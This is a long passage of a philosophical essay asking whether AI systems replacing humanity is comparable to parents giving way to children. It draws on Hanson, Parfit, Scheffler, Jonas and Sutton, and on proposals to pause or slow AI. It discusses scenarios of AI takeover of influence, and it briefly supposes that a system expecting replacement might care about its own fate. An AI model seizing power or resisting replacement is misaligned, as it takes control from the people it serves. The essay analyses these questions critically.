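Matthew Barnett, who compared humanity with the aristocracy, makes a related argument that does not depend on how fast values change. *All of Habryka's Comments + Replies* reproduces part of the Effective Altruism Forum debate in which he makes it. Barnett calls everyone now alive "shumanity" and uses "humanity" for all humans who could ever exist. Within about a century shumanity will be gone, and on his account its values will go with it, but humanity will carry on. If AI systems replaced people, everyone now alive would likewise be gone and something new would take their place. Barnett does not think it obvious that this would be much worse, though he stresses that it would not be fine if everyone died.

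The argument conflates two kinds of values. Some of a person's wishes concern her own life, such as seeing her friends or finishing her novel, and these end with her whoever comes next. She may also want children to be fed and courts to be fair. These values can survive ordinary generational turnover if her successors share them, so it matters a great deal whether they do.

Habryka, who heads the software organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in reply in the same thread that shared genes and culture are a much more robust "pointer" to a person's values than anything people are likely to give AI. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so any list used to check a successor would be incomplete. But a human child grows up with much the same body, emotions and surroundings as other people, and will probably care about many of the things the list left out.

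Barnett answered that he meant the AI systems people will actually build, which human writing will shape, not arbitrary machines. He also suggested testing whether such arguments favour an arbitrary group by replacing "human values" with "North American values". The arguments do sound parochial after that change, but probably because North Americans share so much with everyone else. A Canadian could leave the future to people in Kenya or Japan and expect them to comfort their children and mourn their dead. The comparison would help Barnett only if AI systems were about as similar to people as people on different continents are to one another.

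Barnett also argues that even if human values disappeared, AI systems might live well, and an impartial utilitarian, who counts everyone's well-being equally, would not mind that they weren't human. That may be right, but the argument, like Shiller's case for making way, depends on how good the successors' lives would be and not on the comparison with human generations.

### The amount of change and its speed

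Aaronson thinks the speed of change matters most. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says people can accept a 1% change in each generation, even if it eventually produces a very different future. They find an abrupt takeover much more alarming, partly because they have less chance to influence whatever replaces them.

Values can change by the same amount at different speeds. As a hypothetical example, suppose we could measure the share of today's values that a successor holds, and each human generation kept 95% of the previous generation's share. Children would score 95%, grandchildren about 90%, and the tenth generation, about three centuries from now, about 60%. An AI system that scored 60% on the day it took over would be as far from today's people as that tenth generation, but the change would happen in one step.

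Someone can accept the tenth generation without having to accept the AI system, because the amount of change isn't all that matters. Change over ten generations gives people ten chances to argue with their children, keep what they think worth keeping and undo mistakes. Some of the missing 40% would be values that people had dropped for good reasons, as they dropped the defence of slavery, whereas the AI system would lack whatever its training had failed to pass on, and nobody would have had time to find out whether it mattered. Slow change is also easier on the people who live through it, since a woman who dies when her grandchildren are running things has never lived under successors who score less than 90%.

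Over a long enough period, the comparison could favour AI. If human values kept drifting at the same rate, they would score 36% after twenty generations, while an AI system whose values never changed would still score 60%. Someone who cared mainly about the distant future might prefer the AI system. But if the AI system also kept only 95% of its score in each of its own generations, and each generation lasted a year or less, as Lo and Zhao assume, its score would fall from 60% to 36% within ten years.

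The example also assumes that human values can drift without limit. Suppose that 70 of every 100 points come from a baseline that every child inherits, and only the other 30 can drift. Human descendants would then never score below 70%, so an AI system that started at 60% would be further from today's people than any later human generation. Hanson told Aaronson that people who fear AI more than human descendants must believe in some core that keeps those descendants within bounds, whatever their technology and culture. Nobody has measured how large that core is, and it would limit drift only while descendants kept inheriting it. People who redesigned their own brains could lose it without any AI taking over.

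## What separates descendants from replacements

A woman's estranged son is still her descendant even if he shares few of her values, and a stranger who shares nearly all of them is not, so descent must involve more than similar values. A continuity condition is a requirement that a successor must meet to count as a descendant rather than a replacement. The main candidates are causal descent, overlapping lives, shared memory and projects, gradual change, endorsement of each step by those who take it, and a recognisable form of life.

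### Causal descent

Hanson's claim that AI systems are "literally our descendants" depends on an unusual definition of genes. In Quillette, he defines people's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. On this definition, most human genes have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AI systems tendencies such as laughter, love, art, law and inquiry, which those systems will pass on to the AI they help to build. Hanson concludes that AI systems will carry people's genes, and that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

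In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is literally any later thing that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier thing caused it. A person's descendants can therefore include novels, computer viruses and pebbles they kick into motion. Hanson accepts this but says that some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. The most deserving inherit many features, need support, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

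If pebbles can be descendants, being a descendant is no reason to be given influence. The reason has to come from Hanson's list of features that make descendants deserving, and one of them, not harming other descendants, is a problem for him. AI systems that pushed people's children aside would lack that feature, so whether they deserve indulgence depends on how they would behave. A reader commenting on the essay also objected that people care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and that calling AI a descendant doesn't make people care about it in the same way.

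*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson confuses genetic and cultural inheritance. People carry several independent lineages, each with its own generations. By Hanson's definition, even the gut bacteria a person excretes are descendants, though few people would value them above a daughter. AI systems will probably inherit human culture, but that would not preserve a family's DNA if the family died out. On this view, people who resist replacement are not making the evolutionary mistake that Hanson describes, because one of their lineages is competing with another. *The demographic transition revisited*, another post on the same blog, attributes falling birth rates to similar competition. People who spend their time and money on acquiring and spreading ideas have less of both for raising children, so a culture can flourish while the families that carry it shrink.

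Archaeologists have found many cases in which people shared a culture without sharing much ancestry. About 4,500 years ago, people in both Iberia and Central Europe used a distinctive set of goods called the Beaker Complex. According to *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, those in Iberia descended mostly from local farmers, while those in Central Europe had substantial ancestry from herders of the eastern steppe. *Revisiting ancient DNA insights into the human history of the Pacific Islands* proposes that in Vanuatu, later arrivals from near New Guinea largely replaced the ancestry of the first settlers. The islanders still speak languages from the family the first settlers brought.

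AI systems could continue one human lineage and end another, so calling them descendants without naming the lineage hides what people would lose. Hanson's appeal to natural selection also works only if AI development resembles the evolution that gave parents their instincts. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Developers who redesign each model and choose which ones to copy are doing something closer to breeding than to natural selection.

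### Overlapping lives and shared memory

The philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity gives a more careful account of what links earlier and later stages. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected if they are directly linked, as when a woman remembers yesterday's conversation or does what she decided to do last week. Connectedness comes in degrees and can fall to zero. At 80 she may remember being 40, and at 40 she may have remembered being 5, but at 80 she remembers nothing of being 5. She is still psychologically continuous with the child, because a chain of overlapping connections joins them. The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* explain that continuity, unlike connectedness, is transitive, so it carries over from link to link.

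Parfit thought these relations matter more than whether someone remains strictly the same person. He imagined a machine that makes an exact replica of a traveller, who then dies of heart failure while the replica lives another forty years. Parfit held that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would think it almost as bad as ordinary death. As deRosset (2023) summarises the view, psychological continuity contains all that matters to people about their own survival.

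Unlike a person, a society has no single memory, so its connections run between people, through conversation, schools, archives and contracts. Fifteen 80-year lives, each overlapping the next by ten years, cover 1,060 years. If each person talked as a child with the one before, the chain could link someone alive now to England a century before the Norman Conquest. A society can easily achieve this kind of continuity even when the two ends of the chain have little in common, so it offers little comfort to someone who worries about the distant future.

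A society can also have several descendants at once. Parfit imagined one person dividing into two and found no answer to which one was the original, but a couple can have two children without raising that puzzle. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, studies branching mathematically, mainly for AI systems that developers copy or retrain. After a change, any characteristic that people want to track, such as honesty, may have no descendants, one, or several. If two branches are exactly alike in structure, no rule based on structure alone can prefer one of them. Human grandchildren and AI systems are not exactly alike, so a rule could tell them apart, but the mathematics can't determine which differences should count. Both could be descendants of people alive today, which would leave open how to divide the inheritance between them.

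The most important difference is what happens to individuals. Suppose an army killed everyone in a town and replaced them with actors who had learned the residents' jobs, songs and quarrels. The town's way of life might continue without a break, but every resident would be dead, and no actor would have any resident's mind. Parfit's consolation applies only to someone whose own psychology continues, so a society's continuity can't make up for what happens to its members.

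Unbroken ancestry does not guarantee continuity either. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's example of human generations that follow one another without any of them knowing that an earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what people mean by "humanity" would be lost. Sauchelli makes a related point in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. If continuity of memory makes people who they are, an event that broke everyone's chain of memories would be an existential risk even if it killed nobody.

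Language models are trained on far more of the human record than any person has read. People also learn about the distant past secondhand. Nobody alive remembers the year 1800, so they know it only from what others wrote down or passed on. But AI systems have less access than people do to what families remember and never write down.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a way to measure such connections for both people and AI systems. He treats an identity as a pattern of information and gives less weight to information that many others also carry. In the simplest version, the pattern consists of independent pieces, and the carriers of each piece share credit for it equally. A carrier's connectedness is its total credit as a fraction of the whole pattern.

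Suppose a woman's identity consists of ten equally informative pieces. Eight are common knowledge with a thousand carriers, including her daughter and an AI system. The other two are private memories, and after her death only her daughter has them. Their connectedness to her is then:

- daughter: (2 + 8/1,000) / 10 ≈ 0.201
- AI system: (8/1,000) / 10 = 0.0008

The daughter scores about 250 times as high. An AI system that had lived with the family for years and kept its own memories of the woman would score much higher. Hendrycks hopes such shared histories will give AI systems their own reason to protect people.

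As a test of descent, the measure has two drawbacks. It rewards distinctive traits over common ones such as kindness, but many people would rather leave the world to someone kind than to someone who remembers their holidays. It also raises an AI system's score for outliving everyone, which should not make it more of a descendant. If everyone else disappeared and a single AI system kept the eight common pieces, its score would jump from 0.0008 to 0.8, because nobody would be left to share the credit.

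### Gradual change and endorsed steps

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity, even with better beings, but accepts very gradual improvement. Each generation would come from the one before and have its approval, and no one would be replaced at any particular moment. She compares this to the evolution of humans from chimps. She contrasts it with a world where chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

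The llama story differs from human evolution in several ways, which are easier to judge one at a time. If the chimps' own brilliant offspring had sterilised the remaining chimps, most people would still object, so descent does not excuse forced replacement. If the clever llamas had left the chimps alone and settled another continent, there would be much less to object to, even though nobody would call them the chimps' descendants. The story is therefore better evidence that sterilising one's predecessors is wrong than that ancestry matters. People make AI systems for their own use, much as the chimps raised llamas, but AI systems compare favourably with the llamas because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the llamas learned nothing from the chimps.

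Panickssery does not think that change has to take many years. She might accept a very fast computer simulation of her family's future evolution, provided that it was accurate and the simulated people were as real as anyone else. Every generation in it would have to live its life in full, because she values her children for themselves and not as a route to grandchildren. This makes lives a better measure of gradual change than years, but it also matters whose lives are counted. An AI lineage might go through fifty small steps in one human generation. That change could be gradual for the AI systems but abrupt for the people living beside them, who would not be part of the lineage.

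If people merged with AI step by step, they would be part of the chain. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. People have not merged with swords, cars or laptops, and combining a brain with an AI system would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. He also expects the human part to become a burden. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks any such period in other fields will probably be over by the time merging is technically possible.

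Endorsement is a hard test to apply. Evolution involved very little of it, since no ancestor of modern humans approved of bigger brains. Parents endorse a particular child by choosing to raise her, but they don't thereby approve of whatever her descendants may become. Small steps can also add up to something that nobody at the start would have accepted. A company might let an AI system draft its contracts, then negotiate them, then sign them. Each manager might reasonably approve the next step, even though the first manager would have been appalled by the final one. Those who approve the later steps may also have grown used to the earlier ones. Approval of each step is therefore worth much more when people can see where the steps are leading and can still reverse them.

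The same problem affects Hendrycks's distinction between growth and replacement in AI systems. An update is growth if it adds abilities and keeps the system's character and memories, and replacement if it overwrites them. A hundred updates could each count as growth and together leave almost nothing of the original. In Parfit's terms, the last version would be continuous with the first but hardly connected to it.

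### Why it matters that others live after us

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that much of what people value depends on the "afterlife", by which he means other people living on after one's own death. He imagines someone who will live to a normal age but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. Few people would be indifferent to this just because they would not be there to see it. Many activities would also seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers, for example, happily work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, but they would have little reason to go on if there were soon to be no patients.

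The asteroid would kill the woman's family and friends, which might explain her whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile and no child has been born for over twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, so living people lose only the prospect of successors. Scheffler still finds it plausible that people would fall into apathy and despair, as they do in the novel. If so, the existence of future strangers matters more to people in some respects than their own survival does, since nobody considers it a catastrophe that everyone alive today will be dead fairly soon.

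Scheffler acknowledges that this is a conjecture about how people would react, and he offers two explanations for the reaction. The first is that people want what they value to last, so they join traditions that will preserve it after they die. The second is that they want some personal relation to the future, so that it seems less like a gathering of strangers and more like "a party one had to leave early". Children help with this, but so do friends, communities and nations, and Scheffler says explicitly that the relationships need not be with biological descendants.

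In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that robots could fill the same role. He changes Scheffler's definition of the afterlife so that it requires only "human-like beings". He takes the infertility case to suggest that people do not need a genetic link to those who come later, only successors who think in similar ways, hold similar values and carry on similar projects. He thinks suitable artificial beings could do all three, and might do it better than children because they would be tougher, less easily distracted and able to survive long journeys through space. Creating them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy. He does not propose that people stop having children, and he wants artificial offspring to be only slightly more able than humans, in case greater abilities made them lose interest in human projects.

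To test this, Danaher reruns the asteroid case with a next generation made up entirely of such beings. He thinks the prospect of their destruction would cause similar despair. He may be right, but that despair would show only that people could come to care about artificial successors, not that such successors would make up for the absence of human ones. A better test would be how much it would comfort the people in James's novel to learn that robots will carry on after them.

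The answer would probably depend on what they had been working on. An astronomer might be delighted that someone would finish her survey of distant galaxies. A cancer researcher would get much less comfort, because Danaher's offspring would be well protected from disease. This is a tension in his proposal, since successors with fewer human weaknesses have reason to continue fewer human projects.

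It also matters whether people want their projects finished or want to take part in them. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny, 2025) examines the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen's proposal that extinction would be bad because it would leave unfinished business, such as science. AI systems could presumably finish it. Masny instead applies Susan Wolf's account of a meaningful life to humanity as a whole. On that account, meaning comes from actively engaging in worthwhile projects, some of which never end, such as making art and treating people decently. An AI system that completed physics by itself would then add meaning to humanity's history only if it already counted as part of humanity.

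### A recognisable form of life

Alexander illustrates his conditions for AI successors, such as consciousness, individuality and curiosity, with two imagined futures. He hopes for one in which AI systems settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly and make art that is beautiful but perhaps as incomprehensible to people as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. He fears one in which an unconscious system turns everything into paperclips.

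He does not assume that an intelligent system will have the other qualities. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which current AI systems lack, and it may arise from only a few kinds of information processing. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to study physics, since even an AI that makes paperclips needs better machines. Music, however, may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and intense pressure to achieve one goal could remove it from an AI system.

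Alexander's conditions describe a successor worth having, and it seems that a successor must also meet some condition of this kind to count as a descendant. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but without complex language, art or science, and many people would say that humanity had ended.

She does not think such qualities are enough, and believes humanity would also end if AI systems replaced people, even if they could do everything people do. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may not matter from the universe's point of view who writes symphonies, but people feel a kinship with their own kind, and it matters to them that humans write them. Sauchelli is not persuaded, and thinks anyone who wants kinship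 to guide practical decisions has to explain why it should matter so much.

He also explores a less restrictive approach for biological successors, under which a later species could count as "us" if it descended from humans and was their "cultural successor", able to appreciate and further develop human culture. Whether AI systems could count depends on what people fundamentally are. Today's kind of AI never could if people are essentially living organisms, but some AI systems might if people are essentially minds and minds can run on computers. Sauchelli doubts that AI systems could count, because he is not yet convinced that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness.

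### Six cases compared

The conditions are easier to judge when applied to particular successors. In the table, the last column concerns approval by the people already there.

| | Causal descent | Gradual change | Overlapping lives | Shared memory and projects | Recognisable form of life | Endorsed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological child | Genes and culture | Yes | Decades | Many | Yes | Usually, by the parents |
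| Adopted child | Culture | Yes | Decades | Many | Yes | By the adoptive parents |
| Immigrants who join a society | Culture, learned later | Usually | Decades | Some at first, then more | Yes | Often, through the society's laws |
| Human conquerors | Little at first | No | Yes, with survivors | Few | Yes | No |
| Uploaded mind | A copy of one person's mind | Mind unchanged, body replaced at once | Possible | Nearly all of that person's | Unclear | By that person |
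| AI agent trained on human text | Culture, mainly through writing | Depends on the handover | Possible | Much of the written record; projects vary | Unclear | By developers and some users |

Adoption shows that parents can have an heir who carries none of their own genes. But an adopted child still inherits from her birth parents the common human capacities for attachment, shame and play, which her adoptive parents rely on to raise her. Adoption therefore does not show that an heir needs no human genes. An AI system has to get any counterpart to those capacities from training.

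Conquest shows that being human is not enough to make successors descendants rather than replacements. Conquerors are conscious individuals with art, curiosity and the other ordinary human traits, so they easily pass Alexander's test for a form of life. They are still replacements, because they take over without the consent of the people already there and mostly pursue their own projects. Alexander reacts the same way to an imaginary alien fleet that comes to seize the Earth.

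Newcomers can also keep parts of an older culture without becoming its heirs. *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool* describes how language, building and farming changed in lowland Britain after Roman rule ended, although some rivers kept their Celtic names. More than two thousand years earlier, people with a different ancestry had arrived in southwestern England. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* found that they buried their dead in monuments earlier farmers had used at three of the twelve older and newer sites it examined. Similarly, being able to quote human poetry would not make an AI humanity's heir.

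Uploading suggests that a successor without a human body need not be a replacement, at least if Parfit is right about survival and the upload is conscious. Not everyone accepts Parfit's view. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is something beyond physical and psychological patterns. Uploading also continues a person better than it continues a society. A world run by copies of a thousand people would preserve those people very well but would hardly preserve anyone else.

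Immigrants are probably the best comparison for a defender of AI succession. They may share no recent ancestors with the people they join, and they learn much of the culture as adults, yet they and their children can become full members of the society. They also change it. *Feeling at home in Vanuatu* describes islands where the descendants of Polynesian newcomers still speak Polynesian languages, while neighbouring peoples have adopted Polynesian words for drinking kava, along with stories about the hero Maui. AI systems might also join human societies and add something of their own.

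But immigrants share the human baseline, and they usually arrive in numbers that let both sides adjust. A country of ten million people can absorb a hundred thousand newcomers a year far more easily than a billion in a week, and developers can copy AI systems at roughly the second rate. Joining a society is also different from taking over most of the influence in it.

Children, adopted children and immigrants differ in ancestry, but they all live for a long time alongside the people they succeed, take up some of their projects and are usually accepted by them. Conquerors may also live alongside the people they conquer, but without shared projects or acceptance. If these conditions matter most, nobody can tell whether an AI system is a descendant just by examining how its developers built it. The same system could be something like a descendant if it worked beside people for generations and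 they came to trust it with more, but something like a conqueror if it took over next year.

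## Death makes parents give way, but AI succession may be a choice

Parents hand over to their children partly because they have no alternative. A farmer of 85 can't go on ploughing for ever, and if nobody follows her the land goes to weeds. As far as anyone knows, nothing similar forces humanity to hand over to AI systems. The resulting objection to the parity claim is short:

1. People accept losing influence to their children partly because they will die and somebody has to follow them.
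2. People could avoid AI succession.
3. Therefore, AI succession lacks one of the reasons that make generational succession acceptable.

Other reasons might still be enough to make AI succession acceptable. Barnett's point that everyone now alive will die and be replaced anyway does not answer the objection. Everyone now in Portugal will die within a century or so, but the Portuguese never have to hand the country over to anyone else, because their children are growing up the whole time.

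### Excuses and justifications

People appeal to necessity either to excuse an action or to justify it. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and he hits a fence, he has an excuse. He could not have stopped, so nobody should blame him, but the damage is the same as if he had hit it on purpose. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm has a justification. He could have kept the cargo, but he did the right thing because the ship would have sunk.

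Death gives parents both an excuse for giving up control and a reason to pass it on. Nobody can blame a farmer for no longer running her farm once she is dead. And since she can't keep it, leaving it to her daughter is better than leaving it to no one. Leaving it in a will also requires little sacrifice, because she gives away only what she can no longer use.

If AI succession were unavoidable, nobody would be to blame for it, but it could still be a catastrophe, as an asteroid strike would be. The parity claim is about how bad the loss is, and an excuse doesn't make the loss smaller. People also lose their excuse if they helped create the emergency. A driver who had known for weeks that his brakes were failing can't plead that he was unable to stop. An AI company that says the race leaves it no choice is in a similar position, because it helps create the race by competing in it.

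Whether handing over to a successor is justified depends on the alternative. A farmer without an heir leaves an empty farm, but without AI succession, human children would take over, as they always have. A defender of AI succession therefore has to show that AI successors would be at least as good as those children.

If humanity dies out one day, AI successors might be better than none. That is a reason to have AI systems ready for that event, but a poor reason to hand over influence sooner, just as a healthy woman of 40 may sensibly make a will without moving out of her house.

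### Parents who never die

To see how much generational succession depends on death, suppose a treatment stopped people ageing at 40 and fatal accidents were rare enough to ignore. Would parents still have to give way to their children?

If parents never died, they would have to share with their descendants. If every adult had a vote and every couple had two children, each generation would be the same size. Once ten more generations had grown up, the first would hold one vote in eleven, even though none of its members had died or done anything wrong. Property would not automatically spread in this way. The first generation could keep all the land and charge the other ten rent forever, which few people would think fair.

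The population would also be eleven times as large. If the land could not feed that many people, the government might make people choose between the treatment and having children. Those who chose the treatment would have no children to share with, so nobody could complain of being left out. People have a duty to share with their children only once they have them, and likewise they owe no power to AI systems that nobody has built.

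The philosopher Hans Jonas would have thought that a society of childless immortals had gone wrong even if it wronged no one. He explained why in a 1991 lecture in Amsterdam, published in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (Jonas, 2009). His argument uses Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the fact that everyone begins life in a world where others have long been at home. Because of natality, there are always people who see things for the first time and wonder at what their elders, settled in their answers and habits, no longer notice. Each newcomer is also genetically unique, which Jonas gave as a reason never to clone human beings. He thought new people could keep arriving only if others died to make room for them, so extending the natural human lifespan would go against the common good. He still considered it a duty to fight early death from hunger, disease and war.

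Advocates of life extension doubt that it would bring stagnation. Fight Aging!'s *We Already Live in a Gerontocracy* argues that society changes over periods much shorter than a lifetime, because people's ambitions extend only a few years ahead. That seems right about fashions and careers but is less convincing about values, since the survey evidence suggests that most adults keep the outlook they formed when young.

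Science offers a better test of what happens when an older generation leaves. The physicist Max Planck said that new truths win because their opponents die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this effect among 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They took 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with similar fields whose eminent scientists had not died.

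After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the field grew by an estimated 5.2%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no growth. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

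Outsiders seem to have stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars controlled money or journals. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

This supports Jonas in one respect, because it suggests that leaders can hold a field back merely by being there. But it does not show that they had to die, since retiring at 61 might have had much the same effect. The newcomers came mainly from other fields, and the result does not depend on their being young. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying it to sciences organised differently, so it can hardly settle how parliaments or families should work.

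Parents who never died would therefore owe their children a share of power and have good reason to leave the top posts after a decade or two, but they could keep their homes, their votes and part of the farm. Humanity is in roughly the same position, since new generations replace old ones and it has no known end date. Because death doesn't force humanity to hand over power, even AI systems with strong moral claims would be entitled only to something like what these children get, and AI succession gives them far more.

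Language models would make poor newcomers if someone turned Jonas's argument around and said that humanity has grown set in its ways and needs AI systems to renew it. A language model starts from an enormous amount of what people have already written, which is nearly the opposite of seeing the world for the first time, and copying it a million times does not produce a million new beginnings. Sutton told Patel that he expects other systems to overtake such models by learning as he thinks infants do, by trying things and seeing what happens. Those systems would be more like Jonas's newcomers, but they would also inherit less from people and lack the human baseline that every child starts with.

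### Sutton's case that nobody can stop it

Sutton rejects the objection's second premise. He thinks succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, and he gave Patel a four-step argument for this:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
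4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is true, but people can hold back a technology without a world government. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1987 despite their many other disagreements.

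That treaty also illustrates Sutton's worry. It collapsed in 2019, and a ban on superintelligence might need to fail only once. If a ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, those chances would be about 90% and 61%. Nobody knows the real figure. But just as medicine is worth having although every patient eventually dies, a ban that failed after a century could still be worthwhile, because it would have spared nearly everyone alive when it began.

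The second step looks likely, and succession may not require researchers to complete it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so they treat the date as partly a matter of choice. Sutton expects people to understand the minds they design, whereas parents produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. If companies can build superintelligence without understanding it, succession becomes more likely and more worrying.

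The third step predicts what people will decide but doesn't show that they could not decide otherwise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks that new technologies develop where the money is, but that regulation changes where the money is.

The fourth step is hard to judge because intelligence is only loosely connected to power among people, but much more closely between species. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide whether to use it, and no chimpanzee has ever had a say in human affairs. Superintelligent systems might resemble the physicists and work for institutions that people control. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would last, since competition could push people to delegate more and more, even to obedient systems.

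Even if all four steps are right, they do not show that AI succession is inevitable, because Sutton's conclusion also covers augmented humans. People who improved their own minds might keep most of the influence. If either outcome is still possible, AI succession is at least partly a choice.

### What one company, one country and everyone together can avoid

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic, acting alone, put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

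For the world as a whole, the delay is probably much shorter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in this model, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has paused one training run, but the rest of its research continues, as does everyone else's.

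A government can do more. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay is so small because companies carry on with their previous model while they wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

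One country could impose longer delays, but only until others caught up. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement.

AI succession would not happen if every country and company capable of building such systems agreed not to, but that agreement is hard to reach. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The pressure is real, but countries and companies could still avoid succession by agreement,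 whereas parents cannot avoid death that way.

No such treaty is ready to sign. The employees' statement says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Under any agreement, companies would also need a credible way to prove that they had slowed down. So AI succession may be avoidable in principle but not yet in practice, though people can decide whether to build the tools.

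Delay is also different from avoidance. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the car has to stop, because slowing from 90 km/h to 50 would not remove the danger, and he thinks Anthropic's offer of a 14-day waiting period amounts to slowing only to 85. Slowing down does give the driver longer to notice the edge, but that helps only if she is willing to brake when she sees it.

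*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first claim would excuse developers for continuing, and the second would justify it. Amodei's reasons for thinking a pause undesirable are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI could bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. These are reasons to build powerful AI, which is different from putting it in charge. A hospital could use an AI system to discover treatments and still have people run the hospital. Someone could therefore accept everything Amodei says about pausing and still think AI succession both avoidable and wrong.

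### Living under one's successors

Death also limits how long parents live under their successors. Their lives overlap for decades, but parents keep plenty of power for most of that time, and they usually have few years left once their children hold nearly all the power. If AI systems took over most influence in 2040, someone born in 2020 might live under them for sixty years.

Jonas wrote that he still loved the poems and pictures he had grown old with, but that contemporary art had become foreign to him. He would have found it frightening if everything else had become foreign too, and he took comfort in knowing that he would not live to see it. If AI were rapidly changing the world, a 20-year-old could not expect that comfort for a very long time.

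On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson hopes that older minds displaced by improved descendants will at least be able to retire to some margin and live off their investments. He adds that this is "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. He also thinks that a single AI that conquered everything would be less likely than a world of competing minds to respect the property of obsolete humans.

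His second point is plausible, since minds that trade with one another need rules about who owns what. But such rules can leave outsiders unprotected. European settlers in North America had elaborate property laws among themselves while taking Indigenous land.

Secure investments might not be enough either. Suppose a retired woman spends everything her investments earn, so her wealth stays the same while the economy grows. If the economy doubles every 15 years, her share of the world's wealth falls by about a third in ten years. If it doubles every four months, the pace Hanson thinks possible, her share falls to about a billionth of what it was. She could still buy anything that had stayed cheap, but land and electricity might not, and she would be bidding for them against other buyers in an economy that had grown a billionfold.

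In many countries, today's workers pay the pensions of today's retirees and expect the next generation to pay theirs. Workers who are tempted to cheat the old have a reason not to, because they will be old one day. AI systems do not age, so they lack this reason to keep the bargain. They might have a weaker version of it, because developers replace old models with new ones. A system that expected to be replaced, and cared what happened to it afterwards, might want to establish a norm that successors treat their predecessors well.

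Older people can also vote against politicians who threaten their pensions. This works as long as officials, soldiers and police accept the election result, and under AI succession, AI systems might hold many of those jobs.

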